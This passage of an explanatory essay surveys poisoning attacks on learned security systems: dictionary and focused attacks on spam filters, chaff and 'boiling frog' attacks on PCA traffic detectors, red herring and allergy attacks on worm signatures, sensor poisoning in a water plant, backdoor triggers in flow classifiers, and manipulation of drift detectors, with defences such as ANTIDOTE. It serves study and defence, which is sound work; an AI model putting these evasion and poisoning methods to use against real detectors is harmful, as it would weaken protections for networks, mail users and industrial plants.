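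The attack's weak point is that users must train the filter on these messages as ham, which Nelson himself found less plausible than users labelling ordinary attack messages as spam. Many people would mark a newspaper article as spam because they never asked for it. Spammers can avoid this problem by voting "not spam" from their own accounts, as they did at Hotmail and Gmail, but only with providers that learn from such votes.

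Nelson also tested the case where users aren't fooled and label the pseudospam as spam. The headers then no longer give the spammer an advantage, but the filter still gets worse at catching ordinary spam. As the attack grows, nearly 15% of ordinary spam is let through or marked "unsure", a result Nelson called surprising. One possible explanation is that, as in the focused attack, pseudospam adds to the total amount of spam without containing the usual spam words, so those words appear in a smaller share of spam and their scores fall.

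For someone who wants to block legitimate mail, Barreno and colleagues judged that ham labels would give only a small advantage.

### What carries over to current filters?

The SpamBayes results apply most directly to filters that count words in the same way. Nelson listed three, as they were in 2010: Bogofilter, the filter in the Thunderbird email program, and the learning component of SpamAssassin. They divide messages into tokens differently, so the numbers would vary. SpamAssassin also uses handwritten rules, which might weaken an attack or cancel it out.

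In its original form, the dictionary attack would probably fail against filters built on neural networks or language models, although this is an inference from how such models work rather than a measured result. These filters don't keep a separate count for each word, and they can take the surrounding words into account. A model trained on spam-labelled dictionaries could learn that long lists of unconnected words are spam without learning that "meeting" is suspicious in an ordinary sentence. Many of these models also process only a limited amount of text at a time, which would cut off most of a 90,000-word message.

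The focused attack seems more likely to carry over to a model that recognises similar messages, because its messages resemble one expected message and the model could learn the false association too. The closest test is Kaspersky's attack on its own neural network, which needed to poison about 5% of the training data, whereas 1% was often enough against SpamBayes. Kaspersky's network reads only headers and trains on far more mail, so the higher figure doesn't show that neural filters are harder to poison.

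The pseudospam attack closely resembles a modern backdoor attack. The spammer's headers act as the trigger: the filter learns to accept messages that contain them and treats all other mail much as before. Nelson's ham-labelled attack already had this selective effect in 2010, on a filter that did little more than count words. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compares backdoors with *label flipping*, in which the attacker mislabels some of the training examples. It describes backdoors as the targeted threat, because a poisoned model can remain accurate on clean data, while researchers generally use label flipping to study a broad loss of accuracy.

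There is little recent evidence about email itself. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, says that label flipping is particularly effective against spam filters, and that changing a small fraction of spam labels to "legitimate" makes them detect significantly less spam. It lists studies of neural spam filters, including one from 2017 and one from 2022. It is hard to find a published experiment from 2025 or 2026 that poisons a current spam or phishing filter and reports how much legitimate mail it then blocks, so there is no up-to-date equivalent of the 36%.

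How a provider uses a language model may matter more than the model's design. If the provider classifies mail with a fixed model, neither a user who clicks "report spam" nor an attacker can change it. If the provider regularly retrains the model on those reports, an attacker has the same opportunity as with SpamBayes, although the number of messages needed is unknown. A provider can also run a fixed language model alongside a small classifier that learns each user's preferences. An attacker could then target the small classifier, which learns from one person's mail and may have only a few examples of any given word.

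## How can an intrusion detector be taught to accept an attack?

Intrusion detectors learn from traffic, captured attacks or sensor readings, and an attacker who can add to that material may be able to make a detector accept a later attack. With the detector that draws a sphere round its training data, the attacker did this by moving the sphere's centre. The PCA detector models normal traffic as a flat surface, which an attacker can tilt.

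### Tilting the normal subspace

The Abilene backbone had 12 sites where customers' traffic entered and left the network. Fifteen two-way links joined the sites, and each site also had one link for traffic entering the network and one for traffic leaving it. The detector monitors the volume of traffic in each direction on each link, which gives 54 volumes. A *flow* is all the traffic that enters at one site and leaves at another, or at the same site. There are 144 flows, and each volume is the sum of the flows that cross the link in that direction.

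PCA subtracts each link's average volume, then finds the direction in this 54-dimensional space along which the observations vary most. Each later direction captures the most remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. On Abilene, four directions capture most of the variation, and they span the normal subspace. The detector splits each new observation into a part in this subspace and a remainder, and raises an alarm if the squared length of the remainder exceeds a threshold.

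A denial-of-service attack along one flow adds the same volume to every link on the flow's route. This usually leaves a large remainder, because ordinary traffic seldom grows on exactly those links. But PCA chooses its directions only by how much the traffic varies. If an attacker makes the traffic on that route vary enough during the training week, the subspace tilts towards the route, and more of the later flood counts as normal variation.

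Suppose two links, A and B, always carry equal volumes of 90, 100 or 110 units. Plotted against each other, the volumes lie on a straight line, which PCA finds. The detector raises an alarm for any point more than 10 units from the line. An attacker plans to send a flood of 30 units across link B when both links would otherwise carry 100. The attacker prepares by sending *chaff*, meaningless extra traffic, across link B during the training week.

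| Chaff on link B during training | Training volumes (A, B) | Distance of the flood from the line |
|---|---|---|
| None | (90, 90), (100, 100), (110, 110) | 21.2 |
| Always 10 units | (90, 100), (100, 110), (110, 120) | 14.1 |
| 0, 10 or 20 units, rising with the traffic | (90, 90), (100, 110), (110, 130) | 8.9 |

If the three volumes are equally common, both kinds of chaff average 10 units. Constant chaff only shifts the line, so the detector still catches the flood, but chaff that rises with the traffic doubles the line's slope and lets the flood through. Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because once the chaff stops, an ordinary busy period with 110 units on both links is also 8.9 units from the line. Any threshold that catches the flood would flag the busy period too.

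### What the attacker controls and knows

In 2009, Rubinstein and colleagues wrote the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. Let Y be the clean training traffic and C the chaff. Let a describe the route of the target flow, with a 1 for each link on the route and a 0 for every other link. The attacker has to

choose C to maximise δ, provided that the detector trained on Y + C accepts y + δa

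where y is the ordinary traffic at the time of the attack and δ is the size of the flood. The total amount of chaff has a limit, and none of it can be negative, because the attacker can add traffic but can't remove anyone else's. As with the attack on support vector machines, every choice of C changes the detector that the attacker has to fool.

The attacker controls either customers' computers at one site or a router there. Rubinstein and colleagues assumed that the attacker doesn't falsify the router's reports of its traffic, because false reports would conflict with those from neighbouring sites and could expose the compromised router.

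They compared attackers with three levels of knowledge:

- An *uninformed* attacker decides at random, at each time step, whether to add a fixed amount of chaff or none.
- A *locally informed* attacker can see the current volume on the link where the chaff enters. This attacker adds chaff only when the volume is above a set level, usually the average, and adds more the further above it the volume rises.
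- A *globally informed* attacker knows the volume on every link, including future volumes, and can add chaff anywhere in the network.

Rubinstein and colleagues called the third attacker's abilities unrealistic and included them to find the limits of the method. The second attacker is more plausible, since many networks export volume records that someone might intercept, and a compromised router can measure the traffic directly. As the two-link example suggests, local knowledge helps because chaff that rises and falls with existing traffic tilts the subspace more than the same amount sent at random.

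### One week, or several

In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues trained the detector on a week of Abilene traffic with simulated chaff, then tested whether it noticed a denial-of-service attack the following week. With clean training data, it missed 4% of attacks. A locally informed attacker could double that rate by adding an average of 4% to the traffic on the links along the target flow. Adding 10% raised the miss rate to 24%. Rubinstein's dissertation, *Secure Learning and Learning for Security*, reports a similar sevenfold increase for 10% extra traffic.

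The detector would therefore still catch about three in four attacks after a week of 10% chaff. An attacker can improve the odds by adding chaff gradually over several weeks. The operators retrain the detector every week and leave out anything it flagged, so a sudden burst of chaff may never reach the training data. A small amount is more likely to get through, and once it has tilted the subspace a little, the retrained detector will let through a larger amount the following week. Rubinstein and colleagues named this the *boiling frog* attack, after the folk tale about a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating up. In the 2008 experiments, increasing the volume by 5% each week for three weeks gave the attacker a 50% chance of evading detection.

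Nelson compared boiling frog attacks in which the amount of chaff grew by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week. The 5% and 15% schedules significantly increased the share of missed attacks within a few weeks. The slower ones took many weeks to do the same but were harder to notice. According to *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (2009), gradual attacks need much less chaff and only moderately more time.

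Individual flows differ from these averages. Nelson found that the two flows connecting Chicago and Los Angeles were unusually close to the normal subspace even in clean data, so a flood along either would leave only a small remainder. An attacker who can choose the route would presumably start with one of these flows.

PCA detectors were also hard to tune well in practice, even without an attacker. Ringberg, Soule and colleagues found this in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, using a week of traffic from Abilene and a second backbone, Geant. They also showed that a routing outage could distort the normal subspace. One setting that operators have to choose is the number of directions in the subspace, but Rubinstein and colleagues found that increasing it gave no useful protection against chaff.

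### ANTIDOTE

PCA is easy to tilt because it measures variation by variance, which squares each observation's distance from the average. A few extreme observations can therefore outweigh all the rest. For example, the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have a variance of 2, but changing the 5 to 100 raises it to 1,522.

The *median absolute deviation* is a more robust measure. It is the median distance of the numbers from their own median. For 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 it is 1, and it is still 1 when the 5 becomes 100.

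Rubinstein and colleagues used this measure in a detector they named ANTIDOTE, which uses an existing algorithm, PCA-GRID, to find the directions in which the median absolute deviation is largest. They also had to change how the detector sets its threshold. The usual formula assumes that the remainders follow a bell curve, but large remainders were more common in the real traffic than a bell curve predicts. Nelson showed that with the new subspace, the old formula would have flagged far too much normal traffic. ANTIDOTE therefore uses a Laplace distribution, in which large values are more likely.

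ANTIDOTE and the original detector performed about equally well on clean data. Nelson compared them on all 144 flows with 10% locally informed chaff. The original detector's balance between missed attacks and false alarms became significantly worse, while ANTIDOTE's changed only slightly. Rubinstein and colleagues reported that with moderate amounts of chaff, the original detector began to perform like one that guesses at random. ANTIDOTE protected nearly all the flows and also rejected more of the poisoned training data.

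Both detectors faced the same chaff on the same network, so the comparison is strong evidence that the choice of statistic matters. But the chaff was meant to increase variance, which PCA uses and ANTIDOTE largely ignores. A median also resists extreme values only while they make up less than half the data, so an attacker who could alter most of the week's observations might still tilt ANTIDOTE's subspace.

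### Signatures learned from the attacker's own worm

A worm is a program that spreads by copying itself from one computer to another. In the 2000s, researchers built systems that could respond to a new worm within minutes by automatically generating *signatures*, patterns of bytes for a network filter to block. These systems learned signatures from captured examples of attacks, so the worm's author wrote much of the training data.

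Polygraph, which Newsome, Karp and Song presented in 2005, was designed for worms that change their code with every copy but must keep a few fixed strings to work. One of its methods builds a signature from the strings that appear in every captured copy, and the filter then blocks any message that contains all of them. The following year, the same researchers described how to defeat it with a *red herring attack*. The attacker adds strings that the worm doesn't need, and Polygraph includes them in the signature. The attacker then leaves one of them out of later copies, which the filter lets through because they no longer contain every string in the signature. According to Rubinstein and colleagues, the attack succeeds because this method tends to overfit, that is, to treat accidental features of its examples as essential.

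The attacker can also leave strings out at random. Suppose a worm has 100 unnecessary strings, and each copy includes each string with 80% probability. If Polygraph learns from five copies, a given string appears in all five with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so about 33 of the strings end up in the signature. A new copy contains all 33 with probability 0.8³³, or about one in 1,600, so the signature would miss almost every later copy. Polygraph would need about 20 copies to get down to one unnecessary string in the signature, and the worm would keep spreading while Polygraph collected them.

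Another of Polygraph's methods works more like SpamBayes. It weights each string by how much more common it is in the suspected worm than in ordinary traffic, adds up the weights of the strings in a message, and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. This method is harder to fool by leaving out a string, because it doesn't require all of them to be present. In Newsome and colleagues' *correlated outlier* attack on it, the worm's author adds strings to the worm that tend to occur together in a small share of legitimate messages.

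For example, the worm's essential strings might have a total weight of 6, and the borrowed strings 7.5. Once the worm's author drops the borrowed strings, the worm scores 6 and the legitimate messages that contain them score 7.5. A threshold below 6 blocks both the worm and those messages, and a threshold above 7.5 blocks neither. A threshold in between is worse than either, because it blocks the legitimate messages and lets the worm through.

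An *allergy attack* makes a detector block legitimate traffic, and it doesn't require a real worm. Autograph, which Kim and Karp presented in 2004, generates signatures from the traffic of computers that seem to be infected, for instance because they try to connect to many addresses in turn. Chung and Mok showed in 2006 how an attacker can exploit this. The attacker first scans the network from one computer, so that Autograph treats it as infected, and then uses that computer to imitate legitimate requests, such as requests for one page on a company's website. Autograph generates a signature from these requests, and the filter blocks everyone who asks for the page.

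A stored sample of normal traffic gives some protection, because the system can discard any signature that matches traffic in the sample. But the sample can't contain requests for pages created later, and an attacker can often guess what a new page's address will look like.

In Barreno and colleagues' terms, red herrings are a causative integrity attack because they let a worm through. Allergy attacks are causative availability attacks and can target a single page or service. Correlated outliers are mainly an availability attack, since their immediate effect is to block legitimate messages. If the operators respond by raising the threshold or switching the filter off, the worm gets through as well.

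### Faking the level in a water tank

Industrial control systems run physical processes such as water treatment. Sensors report the state of the process to a controller, which operates the pumps and valves. Many researchers have proposed neural networks to detect attacks on these systems. One popular design is the *autoencoder*, a network that compresses its input into a shorter code and then approximately reconstructs the input from it. After training on normal readings, it reconstructs similar readings well and unusual ones badly. The detector raises an alarm when the reconstruction error stays above a threshold.

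*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) tests whether an attacker could poison such a detector when its operators retrain it on new readings. The attacker has taken over a sensor and plans to falsify its readings to cause physical damage. For example, reporting a low water level in a full tank makes the controller keep filling it until it overflows. The attacker knows everything about the detector, including its trained weights and retraining schedule, but can change only the sensor's output, which goes to both the controller and the detector. The detector doesn't train on readings that set off an alarm.

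The simpler of their two methods works as follows:

1. Start with a normal stretch of readings.
2. Move it halfway towards the readings planned for the attack.
3. If the detector raises an alarm, try a smaller step.
4. If it doesn't, let it retrain on the altered readings.
5. Repeat from the new position until the detector accepts the planned attack or the steps become too small.

Their other method works backwards through the network's training to estimate how changing the poisoned readings would alter the trained weights. It then adjusts the readings in the direction that most reduces the error on the planned attack.

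Kravchik and Shabtai applied both methods to recordings from a small working water treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. They selected ten recorded attacks that involved false sensor readings. Neither method made the detector accept any of them at full strength. When they made the false readings less extreme, the detector accepted four, but one of those needed no poisoning because its error was already below the threshold. For the other three, adding two related devices to the detector's input prevented the poisoning, even of weaker attacks.

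They had expected poisoning to be a serious threat and offered two explanations for the detector's resistance. The first is that physical laws link the readings. A tank's level depends on how much water flows in and out, so a false level contradicts the other sensors' readings. The second is that the network was small. It had enough parameters to learn these relationships, but too few to learn to accept the attack without also changing how it handled normal readings. Many of the recorded attacks were also extreme. One used a false level of 1.8 on a scale where the training readings ran from 0 to 1.

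The result changed a year later. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, used the same plant and similar algorithms but chose seven attacks, all on water-level sensors. The earlier study had used the false readings in the recordings, which did not include the true levels. The new one simulated the attacks by altering normal readings, so the true values were known. It also scaled the training data to between −0.5 and 0.5 and let the network output values from −1 to 1, which left some room for readings outside the normal range.

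When the detector examined two consecutive readings at a time, the simpler method succeeded with all seven attacks and needed between 1 and 11 poisoned samples. With longer sequences, it succeeded with six, though some took more than 30 samples. The backward method succeeded with six attacks at the shortest sequence length and four at the longest.

These results cast doubt on the idea that extra sensors make a detector safe. In 2020, poisoning failed to make the detector accept two attacks on the first tank when the detector monitored a valve and a pump as well as a level sensor and a flow sensor. In 2021, the detector monitored the same four devices, again two readings at a time and with a threshold of 0.2, but one or two poisoned samples were enough to make it accept those attacks. The new simulation and scaling may account for the difference, but the later paper doesn't cite the earlier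 one or explain the reversal. The resistance found in 2020 is therefore better treated as specific to that experiment than as a general property of physical data.

The later results also have limits. Most of the attacks succeeded against a threshold of 0.2, but Kravchik and colleagues found that a threshold as low as 0.05 could work without causing false alarms. When they lowered it to 0.1, many of the attacks they retested failed. Longer sequences also made poisoning harder and reduced overall detection scores by only 2% to 4%.

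In a test with artificial signals, a detector using short sequences and one using long sequences were harder to poison together than separately. One attack needed 62 poisoned samples against the pair, but 8 and 5 against the individual detectors. The original training set was as long as ten samples, so the attacker would have had to send more than six times as much data as the detector first trained on. In that time, operators might notice the attack or the process might change. Both studies used recorded or artificial data, and neither tested poisoning on a running plant.

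### One flow in 100,000

A backdoor only has to add one exception to what the model has learned, whereas the water plant attacker has to shift everything the model classifies as normal. Earlier results with rare triggers suggest that adding an exception can take very little data. Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues tested this on a supervised neural detector in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026). The detector classifies each network conversation from a summary of features such as its duration and how quickly packets followed one another. Researchers in this area also call these conversations flows, in a narrower sense than the word had on Abilene.

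They trained a network with five hidden layers on 80% of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset with more than 80 features for each flow. The poisoned examples taught the network to link an unusual value of one or two features with the "benign" label. An attack flow with this trigger should then pass as benign.

Spelter and colleagues emphasise that poisoning 0.001% of the training data is enough to implant an effective backdoor. Their results for brute-force attacks, in which an intruder tries many passwords, show a steep rise from that level:

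| Share of training data poisoned | Brute-force flows with the trigger that passed as benign |
|---|---|
| 0.001% | 28% |
| 0.002% | 79% |
| 0.005% | 100% |

At 0.001%, this backdoor failed almost three times in four. Some other backdoors did better at low levels, particularly those that used timing features or combined two features. In the tests with two features, accuracy on clean data stayed at about 97%, so an ordinary test before release would not have revealed the backdoor.

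Spelter and colleagues don't report how many flows they poisoned. The dataset contains roughly 16 million flows, so if they trained on 80% of them, poisoning 0.001% would mean about 130 flows and 0.005% about 650.

They assume that the attacker has limited control over the training data and no direct access to the model's internals. This attacker knows less than the water plant attacker, but they don't explain the difficult part, which is how the poisoned flows get into the training set with a "benign" label. Someone who supplies or labels the data could arrange it, but an outsider who can only send traffic would have to rely on the flows being mislabelled.

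The attacker also has to produce the trigger in real traffic, which is harder than changing a number in a table. An intruder can delay their own packets to change their timing, but some of the triggers depend on packets that the target computer sends back, which the intruder can influence only indirectly.

A backdoor may not be necessary, because Spelter and colleagues found that even clean models can be very sensitive to changes in a single feature. In one search for a hidden trigger, changing a feature other than the poisoned one got 80% of malicious flows accepted as benign, and the change was much smaller than the one they found for the poisoned feature. An intruder who can control such a feature could evade the detector without touching its training data. The backdoor was more reliable, at almost 99%, but it requires access that this intruder doesn't need.

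Once Spelter and colleagues had identified the trigger, they removed most of its effect by disabling the neurons that responded most strongly to it and retraining the network on clean data. This reduced the success rate for brute-force flows to between 1% and 3% at most levels of poisoning, but only to 26% at the 0.005% level.

### Who supplies the training data?

The amount of poison in these experiments is a poor guide to how practical the attacks are, because an attacker may find it easier to add 10% to the traffic on one route than to get a few hundred falsely labeled flows into a dataset.

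| Detector | Source of the training data | What the attacker must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| PCA on a backbone | Everyone whose traffic crosses the network | Send extra traffic through one site for a week or more |
| Polygraph | Captured copies of a suspected worm | Release a worm, or messages that look like one |
| Autograph | Computers that seem to be infected | Scan the network from one computer, then send imitation requests |
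| Autoencoder in a water plant | The plant's own sensors | Take over a sensor and learn the detector's weights |
| Neural classifier of flows | A labelled dataset | Get altered flows into the dataset with a "benign" label |

The attacks on worm signatures depend on the most believable assumptions about access. Polygraph and Autograph have to learn from hostile computers, so an attacker can get into the training data just by behaving suspiciously. An allergy attack needs one computer and no inside knowledge, but it works only on systems that turn what they learn into blocking rules without human review.

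Chaff on a backbone is also plausible, because the attacker needs no labels and only has to send traffic. The main obstacle is that ten per cent of a busy route's traffic is a lot of data to send for a week. An attacker with the resources to do it could perhaps spread the flood over many routes instead. Rubinstein and colleagues left poisoning for such distributed attacks to later work.

The water plant attack requires much more of the attacker, including knowledge of the detector's exact weights. Kravchik and colleagues defend their assumptions by arguing that states often sponsor attacks on industrial systems, and that sensors spread over a large area are easier to reach than a guarded control room. Both points are reasonable, but neither explains how an attacker outside the control room would learn the weights. The researchers suggest that an attacker who doesn't know the retraining schedule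 could wait longer between injections, which would make an already slow attack slower.

The backdoor in the flow detector needs the least data, but how the attacker would get access to the training data is the least explained. The attack would be most realistic where an organisation trains on a dataset that someone else collected and labelled, because the attacker could alter the data before the organisation received it. A company that trains only on its own traffic, and labels it carefully, would be much harder to attack this way.

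## Why does retraining give attackers an opening?

A classifier that is never retrained gets worse as legitimate mail and traffic change and as attackers find out what it accepts. But when an organisation retrains, even if it uses only its own data, the new classifier learns from whatever attackers have sent since the last time.

### The case for retraining often

Good word attacks lost nearly all their effect after Lowd and Meek retrained their filters, which is a strong argument for retraining often. But the benefit doesn't last. Bhowmick and Hazarika (2016), in *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering*, describe how spammers responded to retraining by switching disguises, so a filter's owner has to keep retraining.

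A causative attacker can exploit the same policy, especially if the filter gives recent messages extra weight, as Lowd and Meek's did. Suppose a filter trains on 1,000 messages from each of the past ten weeks, and 100 of last week's messages are the attacker's dictionary spam. The attacker wrote 1% of the training set. If the owner counts each of last week's messages five times, the attacker's share rises to 500 out of 14,000, or 3.6%.

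The system's owner wants to give extra weight to real changes and none to attacks, but the training data may not show which is which.

### When an attack looks like an ordinary change

Suppose an office receives 1,000 messages in a week. Five are real invoices from suppliers, and 95 are fake invoices, which users report as spam. Nobody there has seen fake invoices before, and the filter records no feature that distinguishes them from real ones.

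Perhaps a gang has started sending an office fake invoices and will continue. Blocking everything that looks like an invoice would stop 95 fakes a week but lose 5 legitimate messages. Even if losing a legitimate message is ten times as bad as receiving spam, blocking is the better choice.

Or perhaps a supplier's rival sent the fake invoices to corrupt the filter, and will stop once the filter has retrained. Next week's mail will then contain only the five real invoices, and a filter that has learned to block them will do so without catching any fakes.

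The filter has the same 1,000 messages whether an attacker poisoned the training data or the mail changed naturally. In the mixture formula (1 − α)P + αQ, P is the office's ordinary mail, Q is the fake invoices and α is 9.5%. The formula describes both the poisoned training data and the new distribution after a natural change. If the attacker's messages are independent draws from Q, any given training set is equally likely in both cases. A statistical test that flags 90% of such attacks will therefore also flag 90% of such natural changes, however much of that week's mail it examines.

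The owner needs information from outside the data, and the right kind depends on what the attacker has falsified. In this example every label is correct, because the fake invoices really are spam, so asking trusted staff to check the labels would achieve nothing. *Provenance*, a record of where each message came from, would be more useful, since a supplier's invoices should come from a domain the office has dealt with before. Trusted labels help when the existing labels are in doubt. For example, if many accounts suddenly vote that a newsletter is spam, the owner can ask a few users known to be genuine whether they have changed their minds.

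Waiting to see whether the fake invoices keep coming can also help the owner, but some would get through in the meantime, and a patient attacker could keep sending them.

Virus Bulletin describes another proposal, in which the filter would trust a word's score only if an attacker would be unlikely to guess that the word belongs to a particular person's vocabulary. The filter would move the scores of common words to a neutral 0.5. This gives up some useful evidence, and it wouldn't stop a rival who already knows the names of the victim's clients.

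### Which attacks still leave traces?

An attack can look exactly like a natural change, but not every attack does. The original dictionary attack is easy to recognise because it uses messages containing 90,000 unconnected words, which no ordinary change in someone's mail would produce. The best attack on a detector that draws a sphere round its data sends many points to one spot on the boundary, where legitimate traffic is unlikely to gather so densely.

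Attackers can remove such traces by splitting the dictionary into messages of normal length, scattering the points, or adding chaff to network traffic over months instead of weeks, but each of these makes the attack slower or weaker. Backdoors are harder to spot even without these measures, because a few hundred poisoned flows among millions hardly affect any overall statistic.

Targeted attacks can also be hard to detect, because the usual performance measures average over many items and may barely change when an attack alters the answers for only a few. Burkard and Lagesse (2017), in *Analysis of Causative Attacks Against SVMs Learning from Data Streams*, noted that the existing literature offered no measure for detecting a causative attack in progress. They examined how a targeted attack on a support vector machine affected the usual measures, then proposed a new measure and compared it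 with them.

### Turning a drift detector against its owner

Many systems retrain when a *drift detector* signals that the data have changed. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes the usual arrangement. The detector tracks the classifier's error rate or some statistic of the data. A small change triggers a warning, and the system starts saving recent examples and training a new classifier on them in the background. If the change grows, the detector signals drift and the new classifier replaces the old one.

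This avoids the cost of retraining when nothing has changed. But someone who can influence the tracked statistic can influence when the system retrains.

Suppose a detector compares the error rate on the latest 1,000 messages with a long-run rate of 3%, and signals drift if the recent rate is more than 5 percentage points higher. An attacker can cause a false alarm by sending messages that the filter will misclassify. If the attacker sends 52 of the 1,000 messages and the filter makes its usual mistakes on the rest, the error rate is just over 8%. The new classifier then trains on those 1,000 messages alone. The attacker's messages make up 5.2% of this training set, compared with about 0.1% if the classifier had trained on a history of 50,000 messages.

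An attacker can also hide a real change. If a new kind of spam raises the error rate on everyone else's mail to 10%, the attacker can send messages that the filter classifies correctly. Once these make up 20% of all mail, the overall error rate falls to 8% and the detector raises no alarm. In this example, hiding a change takes almost four times as many messages as faking one.

Korycki and Krawczyk describe a third way for attackers to do harm. When experts can label only a few examples, systems often select the ones that look new. Poisoned examples look new, so they use up the experts' time even if the experts label every one correctly.

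### Scattered poison and false concepts

Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish two ways to poison a data stream. In *instance-based* poisoning, the attacker inserts individual examples with false labels or altered features. In *concept-based* poisoning, the inserted examples form a coherent group, like a real new kind of mail or traffic. Concept-based poisoning requires more knowledge of the data, but defenses that look for outliers or noise will miss it.

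Instance-based poisoning interferes with adaptation to real drift. It also seems able to cause false alarms in detectors that track the error rate, because enough scattered false labels will raise that rate, although some researchers say it doesn't cause them. Concept-based poisoning can both interfere with adaptation and cause false alarms.

Their own drift detector is a small neural network, a restricted Boltzmann machine, that learns to reconstruct its input. It works as follows:

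1. The network processes recent examples in small batches and measures how badly it reconstructs each batch.
2. It calculates the trend in this error over time.
3. A statistical test checks whether the earlier trend helps to predict the next one.
4. If it doesn't, the detector signals drift.

Two changes make the network harder to poison. One limits how much extreme examples can alter its weights during training. The other adds a model of noise, which lets the network switch off inputs that seem corrupted.

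Korycki and Krawczyk compared their drift detector with five existing ones on 12 streams of between 1 million and 9.6 million examples. Six streams were artificial, and the real ones included two sets of network attack data. All the detectors controlled the same kind of classifier. For instance-based poisoning, they gave false labels to between 5% and 25% of the examples, chosen at random. At 5% and 10%, every system lost accuracy but remained usable. At higher levels, the existing detectors began to fail, and in many cases their classifiers came close to guessing at random.

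Concept-based poisoning inserted between 10 and 100 artificial groups of 250 examples each. With every existing detector, the classifier ended up doing worse than random guessing. Even 100 groups contain only 25,000 examples, about 2.5% of the shortest streams and less of longer ones. A small number of coherent poisoned examples therefore did more damage than false labels on a quarter of the data.

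The new detector ranked first on all 12 streams under both kinds of attack, and kept that lead when only 5% to 30% of the examples had labels. Limiting extreme examples helped more against scattered poison, while the noise model helped more against false concepts. Without either, the network did only slightly better than the existing detectors.

The size of the advantage is hard to judge from the scores. On one set of intrusion data with scattered poison, the new detector scored 0.83 and the others 0.60 to 0.69. Korycki and Krawczyk define this score as a relative loss of performance, so a higher number should mean more damage, but they treat higher scores as better. The numbers make more sense as the share of performance that survived the attack. The accuracy curves that Korycki and Krawczyk describe do support the ranking.

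As the invoice example shows, no detector can separate an attack from a natural change that produces the same data. Korycki and Krawczyk assume that real drift becomes steadily more common, while attacks come and go and make up a small part of the stream. That is a reasonable guess about many attackers, but a persistent one could violate it. Their simulated attacker also chose labels at random or generated artificial groups, and didn't design the poison to fool their detector.

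### Do drift alarms point to the poison?

An operator might hope to use drift alarms to find poisoned examples. In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) tested whether drift alarms coincide with poisoning. They used IoTID20, a public dataset of traffic from household and other small networked devices. They trained five classifiers that learn from a stream and poisoned between 0% and 100% of the training examples, either changing the labels or adding random noise to the features. They then applied three drift detectors to the classifiers' output and analysed the one that raised the most alarms.

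In tests without noise, none of the detector's alarms coincided with a poisoned example, meaning one whose label had been changed. In tests with noise, at most one alarm per test did. In one of these, at 40% poisoning, one of the detector's 24 alarms did.

These results fit the view that drift alarms are poor evidence of poisoning, but the experiment is only weak evidence for it. At 100% poisoning, every training example has a false label, so any alarm about a training example should coincide with a poisoned one, yet the count was zero. At 40%, about 10 of 24 randomly placed alarms would coincide with poisoned examples. The alarms may have referred to different data from the poisoned examples, in which case their positions can't show whether the detector responded to the attack.

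The classifiers were a weak test too. Three of the five had an accuracy of 94.2% on clean data, and their other scores match those of a classifier that gives every item the more common label. When the researchers changed every label, accuracy fell to 5.8%, as it would if the classifier now gave every item the less common label. One of these classifiers set off 13 alarms with clean training data and 10 with every label changed, so the attack was not apparent from its alarm count. Nwokoye and colleagues used a single dataset and left repeated runs and tests of statistical significance to later work.

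### Drift caused by evasion

*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) uses "adversarial drift" in a different sense, to mean the change that evasion causes in the data a classifier receives after deployment. Only malicious items change, and how they change depends on the classifier the attacker is trying to fool.

If the drift comes from evasion, the owner should train on the new examples, provided their labels are correct. But if it comes from poisoning, training on them completes the attack.

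Sethi and Kantardzic mainly studied how to detect evasion when labels are scarce. Detectors that monitor unlabelled data react to any change, whether or not it makes the classifier less accurate, and the false alarms waste labelling effort. One of their earlier methods counts only items in the uncertain region near the classifier's boundary. Attackers can learn to avoid that region, so Sethi and Kantardzic proposed a system of several models that prepares for attacks before they begin. In their simulations, it detected adversarial drift missed by existing methods that use few labels, and it needed labels for less than 6% of the data on average.

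Sethi and Kantardzic also describe a case in which retraining fails even with correct labels. If attackers learn enough about legitimate items to imitate them perfectly, no classifier can separate the two with the existing features, and the owner has to find new ones. They conclude that it can be worth making evasion slightly easier if that keeps attacks detectable and recovery possible.

### Testing a new model before it takes over

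A drift alarm is a reason to train a new model, but the new model may be worse than the one it would replace. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, studied a check that operators of an intrusion detector can make before switching models. The operators test both models on the same 32 newly labelled network flows, half of them attacks. In the strict version of the check, the new model takes over only if it has the higher *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of attacks it catches and the share of benign flows it accepts.

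In one experiment the traffic didn't change, but the system proposed new models at random times, which resembles a series of false alarms. The running model had trained on 2,000 flows from each category, and the new ones trained on either 512 or 2,000. The table gives the change in balanced accuracy, in percentage points, compared with never replacing the model.

| Dataset | Always replace, 512 flows | Strict check, 512 flows | Always replace, 2,000 flows |
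|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2017 | −1.70 | −0.03 | +0.19 |
| UNSW-NB15 | −0.65 | −0.19 | −0.02 |
| ToN-IoT | −0.24 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

False alarms did harm when the new models had less training data than the old one, and the check prevented most of that harm. When the models had equal amounts of data, false alarms did little harm. An attacker who causes false alarms therefore gains most from a system that trains each new model on a short buffer of recent examples, even before poisoning any data.

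When the traffic did change gradually, always replacing the model was better than never replacing it. With 2,000 flows per category, balanced accuracy rose by 7.1, 3.9 and 1.1 points on the three datasets, and the check added no clear benefit on average. Across 250 alarms in an earlier set-up, the size of the drift signal had almost no correlation with the later benefit of replacement, while the running model's recent loss of accuracy predicted that benefit fairly well.

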